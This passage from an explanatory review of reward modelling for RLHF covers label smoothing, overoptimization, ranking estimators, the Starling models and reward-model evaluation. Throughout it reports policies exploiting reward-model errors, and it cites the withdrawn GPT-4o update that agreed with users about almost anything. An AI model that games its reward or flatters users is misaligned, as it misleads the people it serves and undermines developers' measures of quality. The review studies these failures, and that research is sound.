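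The argument for IDS depends on how fast the rewards change relative to the labels. For a pair compared $k$ times out of $n$, the reward gap changes at a speed proportional to $\alpha k/n$, while the labels change at speed $\beta$. If $\beta$ is much smaller than $\alpha k/n$, the rewards fit the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. If $\beta$ is much larger, the labels drift to the model's initial prediction of one half before the rewards have changed much, and the gap stays near zero. The boundary between these cases is at about $k=\beta n/\alpha$ comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that the rewards for a well-covered pair end up closely matching its observed win rate, provided that training lasts much longer than the rewards take to adjust and much less time than the labels take.

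The second condition is necessary in their analysis. In their equations, the predicted win rate moves toward $\mu y+(1-\mu)(1-y)$, where $\mu$ is the observed win rate and $y$ is the label. This target equals $\mu$ when $y$ is 1 and moves toward one half as the label softens. Because the label follows the prediction, both settle only at one half. They prove in an appendix that the only stationary point gives all arms equal rewards, even with unlimited data. By their analysis, then, the method works only if the developer chooses suitable step sizes and stops before the differences between rewards disappear.

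But the analysis doesn't quite match the algorithm. It uses one label per pair, counted as $y$ for wins and $1-y$ for losses, while the algorithm keeps a separate label for each comparison and moves it toward the model's prediction. Once every label equals the prediction, the gradient of the loss is zero whatever the rewards are, so training can also come to rest at unequal rewards. For a single pair, with small steps from equal rewards, the gap $g$ settles approximately where

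$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} + \frac{\beta n}{\alpha k}\,g = \mu .$$

Maximum likelihood with a quadratic penalty on the gap has the same solution. The penalty has little effect on pairs with many comparisons but dominates for pairs with few. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.001$ and $n=60$, a response that won its only comparison ends up around 0.1 ahead, whereas maximum likelihood without the penalty would put it infinitely far ahead. The step sizes still matter because their ratio sets the strength of the penalty, but stopping at the right moment may matter less than the appendix implies.

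Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the original labels and gives less weight to comparisons where the model's prediction is uncertain. The true rewards are a stationary point of this variant, but it overfit and did worse than IDS in preliminary experiments. They suggest that results for unlimited data may not reliably predict performance on small samples.

### The experiments

The bandit experiment extended the three-armed problem to 10 and 20 arms, with 60 comparisons and the step sizes just mentioned. The loss on new comparisons rose during training for both MLE and pessimistic MLE, and both led to overoptimized policies. With IDS, the loss fell until it leveled off, and the policy reached the best reward as the KL constraint loosened.

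Pessimistic MLE failed here even though it should in theory offer protection in this kind of case. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the unbounded reward is the cause, which is plausible because subtracting a finite penalty can't correct an estimate that goes to infinity. They ran only one random seed and note that the outcome depends heavily on the sample. The experiment therefore shows that IDS can succeed where the other methods fail, but not how often it does.

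For the neural network experiments, they used Anthropic's data set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They relabeled the comparisons with BTL noise, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and then a policy of 125 million parameters. The MLE reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss of the IDS models kept falling until it converged. The policy's true reward dropped after a few thousand training steps under MLE but kept growing under IDS.

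Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could hurt the model. That step alone would keep a loss curve from rising much. They chose checkpoints on a validation set and reported losses on a separate test set, so the reported losses are still fair.

Second, they set $\beta=0.7$, which updates labels much faster than their theorem assumes. After two updates an original label has a weight of only 9%. Each update removes at least 70% of the remaining distance between label and prediction, so all later epochs together push the model less than half as hard as the first. In this setting IDS looks a lot like a soft form of early stopping. It still beat ordinary early stopping, since the MLE policies it outperformed used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

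On a second data set, of summaries, MLE's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely dropped and the two methods had similar losses, but the IDS policy still earned a significantly higher true reward. This is evidence against treating overfitting and overoptimization as one problem. Gao and colleagues, however, found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization.

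### Variance or bias

The three-armed example shows the effect of variance, meaning chance in how a few comparisons turn out. In their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues concede that bias may also contribute. A biased reward model would be wrong even if labelers repeated every comparison a thousand times.

The experiment behind the overoptimization curve is evidence that noisy labels aren't the only cause of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so their labels contained no noise. Arm 1 would always beat arm 3 under that rule, so the mistake in the example couldn't happen. The gold score still rose and then fell. In a side experiment, training the reward model for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while training it for one epoch on four times as much data raised the score substantially.

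Even with noise-free labels, limited data causes some error, because the reward model must extrapolate to responses unlike those in the comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They ran the experiment with noise-free labels and again with BTL labels, about a third of which were reversed. In both cases, the highest gold score grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest reward model.

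Gao and colleagues blame overoptimization mainly on the policy moving away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will write answers that are far too long. They also show that independent, normally distributed error can't by itself make the gold score fall. If such error has the same variance as the true reward, the policy gains half a point of true reward for every point of measured reward.

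In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization more sharply. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score higher on its reward model, even on validation prompts, while user satisfaction declines. Lambert's example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after three days because it agreed with users about almost anything. The update used a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and it had done well in offline benchmarks and A/B tests. Smoothing the labels of rare comparisons would not obviously have helped, since the problem was which kinds of responses got high ratings. In his book, Lambert calls it an open question which kinds of training error produce such failures.

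The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward error with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than under any exponential decay. A policy can then assign a total probability of about $1/t$ to responses with an error above $t$. This raises its average measured reward by about one point, while its KL divergence from the starting model shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows. So a policy can get a very high measured reward while staying close to the starting model and without improving its true reward. The infinite reward of arm 3 is an extreme case of this kind of error.

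Real reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two, including Starling-7B-alpha, which Zhu helped to develop. Its scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found inputs that scored only about two points above the average, and they were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that light-tailed error can't cause overoptimization if it is independent of true quality. Since overoptimization does occur, they infer that the error and true quality are probably related, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

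Uneven data coverage could create such a relation. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it is large when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and absent otherwise. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields responses with a true reward of at most 1, even though better ones exist and the reward model scores them without error. Ordinary sampling error would have this pattern if data were scarce for mediocre responses and plentiful for good ones. This explanation is close to Zhu's view but doesn't require noisy labels.

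### Collecting new comparisons

If missing data cause overoptimization, fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses should reduce it. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect these comparisons, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount, so each extra round would add less than the one before.

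Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but it stayed positive after four rounds when the policy was restarted from the original model each time.

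Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a constant-size sample. This supports the view that sparse data are a large part of the problem. The remaining overoptimization is harder to interpret, because the main reward models had only 70 million parameters and each round added comparisons for just 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues also found that when a round started from a strongly overoptimized policy, the policy rarely recovered.

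New data can also make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a feedback loop in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model and the data from its responses then reinforce that error. Jordan also co-wrote the IDS paper. In their small neural network experiments, the loop was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model helped substantially. Such an error is statistical bias, so more comparisons would not remove it. The paper's main simulation also kept only the 50 most recent samples for retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all their data.

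Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that lowers the scores of responses the reward model currently overrates, especially those whose scores would change most with further training. They tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and had another AI model judge the answers to 817 questions. A version that consulted the source of the preference labels when choosing responses beat standard iterated RLHF by 440 answers to 256, with the rest tied. Developers can't usually consult that source for every candidate response, and the version that instead estimated the error from successive reward models won by only 242 to 201.

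## Rankings of several responses and feedback from AI

A labeler who ranks nine responses to a prompt produces 36 comparisons. Collecting the same comparisons as separate pairs would mean reading 72 texts instead of nine. Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to fit a reward model to such rankings, and in 2023 Zhu used one of these methods to train a chat model on GPT-4's rankings.

### Two estimators

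The full likelihood estimator chooses the rewards that make the complete rankings most probable under PL. The split estimator, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, breaks each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and applies the BTL loss to each pair.

For the ranking A, B, C, the full likelihood has one term for choosing A from all three and another for choosing B over C. The split loss has a term for each of the three pairs and treats them as separate evidence, although A's win over C follows from the other two results.

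Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge if PL is true. The bound for the split estimator has the same form as the bound for single pairs, with $n$ counting rankings and $\Sigma_D$ averaging over all the pairs inside them. The additional pairs therefore tighten the bound only by improving coverage. The bound for the full likelihood is worse because it has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root. With nine responses, that factor alone multiplies the number of rankings needed by 6,561.

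They think this factor probably comes from a loose analysis, and their large-sample result supports them. As $n$ grows, the full likelihood has the smaller variance, as statistical theory predicts for the MLE of a correct model. The size of the advantage is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good:

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent independent pairs, full likelihood | Equivalent independent pairs, split | Extra rankings the split estimator needs |
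|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14% |

A ranking of nine responses therefore carries about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, not 36, and splitting it into pairs loses only a little of that information. The loss is larger for bad responses. If one response is far worse than eight equal ones, the split estimator needs about 53% more rankings to estimate its reward equally well. Splitting loses almost no information about a response that is far better than the others.

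Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and varied the number of rankings from 10 to 500. Both estimators converged. The one that used the full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was wider at K = 9.

### When the ranking model is wrong

The full likelihood is more efficient only if PL is true. PL implies that adding a response to the list doesn't change the odds between two others, but near-duplicates break this rule. Suppose 55% of labelers like short answers and 45% like long ones, and they rank one short answer and two nearly identical long answers. The odds that the short answer beats a single long answer are 1.2 to 1. The short answer still comes first 55% of the time when both long answers are on the list, but each long answer comes first only 22.5% of the time,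 so the odds of the short answer taking first place rather than a particular long one are now 2.4 to 1.

With unlimited data of this kind, the split estimator gives the short answer the higher reward and correctly predicts that it wins 55% of its comparisons. The full likelihood gives it the lower reward and predicts 49%. This happens because the short answer comes last 45% of the time and, when the rewards start equal, ranking last of three lowers a response's reward more than ranking first raises it.

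The split estimator needs only each pair to follow BTL, which is a weaker condition than requiring whole rankings to follow PL. A developer with rankings of seven responses loses around 12% in efficiency by using it, which seems worthwhile if the list contains several responses in the same style.

Labelers may also be inconsistent in ways that hurt both estimators. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared labelers' ratings of two responses with their direct ranking of the same two. The ratings and the ranking disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI labelers. This suggests that the preferences a reward model learns depend partly on how the developer asks the question, though it doesn't test the PL rule about added responses.

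### Nectar and Starling

In November 2023 Zhu and four Berkeley colleagues released Starling-7B, a chat model trained by RLAIF, which is RLHF with comparisons from an AI model. Their data set, Nectar, has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. GPT-4 ranked the responses, which came from GPT-4 itself, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and other models. The rankings give about 3.8 million pairs, which by the calculation above contain about as much information as 1.6 million independent comparisons if the responses are similar in quality.

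To build the reward model, the team replaced the last layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat with a linear layer that outputs one number, as in the theory. They trained this model with the full likelihood estimator, then used it to train Openchat 3.5, an existing open model, with a policy optimization method called advantage-induced policy alignment (APA).

*Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, compares the model with its base model on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the score rose from 7.81 to 8.09. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-3 model, it rose from 88.51% to 91.99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it fell from 64.3 to 63.9. In 2023 only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had higher MT-Bench scores, though much stronger models have long since overtaken all of these. The results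 don't show whether using the full likelihood helped, because the paper doesn't compare Starling with a model trained on rankings split into pairs.

The team acknowledged the weaknesses. GPT-4 ranked the training data and also graded the benchmarks, so a model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would score well whether or not people liked its answers. Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* that the reward model is likely to share GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats. The Decoder quotes the team's view that the training "primarily enhances the style of the responses", while knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed the same or got slightly worse.

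More rankings from GPT-4 couldn't correct these biases, because the $\theta^\star$ underlying them represents GPT-4's preferences, not people's. The team suggested adding high-quality human data.

A second version followed in 2024, along with a paper at the first Conference on Language Modeling. The new reward model had 34 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-RM-34B* that it was 80.7% accurate on human preferences, compared with 76.2% for the smaller model. On a safety test the gain was only 1.5 points, which could be chance because each test used at most 1,000 prompts. *Starling-LM-7B-beta* gives the new chat model's MT-Bench score as 8.12, just 0.03 above the first version's. The team also changed the base model and replaced APA with PPO, so the small gain is weak evidence about the reward model itself.

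### Preferences or better examples

A strong model can teach a weaker one by comparing the weaker model's answers, as in RLAIF, or by writing answers for the weaker model to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested which works better.

They trained several open base models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For RLAIF, they first fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, they had GPT-4 or Claude pick the better of two answers and trained the model on those choices with DPO. This often raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than ten percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the initial fine-tuning,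 the preference step added little or nothing.

This result is striking because Sharma and colleagues set up the test to favor RLAIF by using the same model to choose the preferred answers in training and to judge the final ones. They conclude that much of the reported benefit of AI feedback came from using a weaker model for the examples than for the comparisons.

Their explanation is close to Zhu's point about coverage. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, the teacher's answers were centered on the 80th percentile of true quality and the student's on the 40th. Even with 500,000 correctly modeled comparisons of its own answers, the student did worse than a model that copied the teacher, because it almost never produced a top response for the labeler to pick. The simulation also suggests that learning from preferences should work better than copying when some of the student's own answers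 are better than the teacher's.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Starling. Nectar contains answers written by GPT-4, and the published results don't include the natural control, Openchat 3.5 fine-tuned on those answers. But Sharma and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, while Starling's policy was trained against a reward model, which can score responses that nobody has compared. Sharma and colleagues also caution against extending their finding to human feedback, since people find it much easier to pick a good answer than to write one.

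*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) reports a more favorable result for AI labelers. Training on their preferences worked about as well as training on human preferences for summarization and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Both results can hold, because AI comparisons can be a good substitute for human comparisons and still be a worse use of a strong model than having it write the answers.

The order of responses also biases AI labelers. GPT-4 tended to give the highest scores to the responses it read first and second, so the Nectar team had to devise a way around this. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) lists position bias as a general weakness of AI feedback. Its remedy is to have the labeler answer the prompt itself, criticize the other answers by comparison with its own, and then choose. With this method, a 13-billion-parameter Llama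 2 model gave feedback that improved the models trained on it. Shuffling the responses would turn position bias into ordinary noise, which more data can reduce, but it would not remove a preference for length.

### Testing a reward model

The real test of a reward model is the quality of the language model trained with it, but that quality is expensive to measure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, looks for cheaper measures that predict it.

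"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the base model wrote 16 responses, and the one the reward model scored highest was paired with one of the others as an example for DPO. The team then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. The best reward model raised the score from 1178 to 1216, equivalent to winning about 55% of the time against the base model. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced models that scored slightly below the base.

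Simple accuracy on pairs of responses judged by people best predicted these results. A reward model's ability to put 20 chatbots in the right overall order had almost no predictive value. Among top reward models, scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results.

Frick and colleagues improved prediction further by scoring each reward model on its weakest categories of prompt, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that the policy exploits any domain where the reward model is weak. This fits the case for pessimism, although a low score in a category can come from bias as well as from too little data.

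With only nine reward models, the paper's headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and that range doesn't account for the many measures the team tried. The two best reward models, both called Athene, also came from Nexusflow, a company Zhu co-founded, though the voters didn't know which model was which.

Starling's larger reward model agreed with human voters on 62.9% of the pairs in this benchmark, well below the 80.7% reported at its release. Both figures come from Chatbot Arena votes, but for this benchmark Frick and colleagues chose 20 strong chatbots whose answers they expected to be hard to tell apart. Even the best AI judges reached only about 69%. A reward model's accuracy therefore means little unless we know which responses it had to compare.

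*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further and argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure. Accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as equally harmful, but errors affect training differently. For example, an error on a response that the policy never produces changes nothing.

### Rewards that a program can check

Frick and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. On pairs of computer programs, the nine reward models picked the correct one between 44% and 74% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On hard science questions, the range was 53% to 59%. A developer can often check answers to tasks like these directly instead of using a reward model.

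Zhu now recommends this for some tasks. Zhu's research has broadened since the RLHF papers. In 2025 Zhu joined Nvidia to work on post-training, evaluation and agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia taps two young Chinese AI experts*. Zhu's company RadixArk has an open-source framework, Miles, that runs reinforcement learning for large language models, according to PyTorch's *Miles* (2026).

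In *Basics of Online RL*, a lesson in Zhu's 2025 DeepLearning.AI course on post-training, Zhu says that a trained reward model works for any open-ended task and is good for chat and safety, but can be less accurate for coding, mathematics and function calling. For those tasks, Zhu favors verifiable rewards, such as comparing a final answer with a known solution or running a program against unit tests. These take more work to prepare, because somebody has to supply the solutions, the tests or a safe place to run the code. Zhu judges the more reliable reward worth the effort.

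Zhu also explains in the lesson which training algorithm suits each kind of reward. PPO works with both kinds and trains an additional model to estimate how much each token, or piece of a word, contributed to the result. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops that model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how the response scored relative to its group. Zhu considers GRPO better suited to rewards based only on whether an answer is right or wrong, although it needs more samples.

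A verifiable reward doesn't have to be inferred from people's choices, but it doesn't always measure what the developer wants. A program can pass every unit test and still fail on an input that no test covers. Many questions also have a correct answer that a simple rule can't recognize, because it can be worded in many ways. *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025) handles such questions by training a model to score a response against a reference answer, and reports better results than with fixed rules. This extends the method beyond mathematics and code, but the reward is again a learned estimate that can be wrong on unfamiliar responses.
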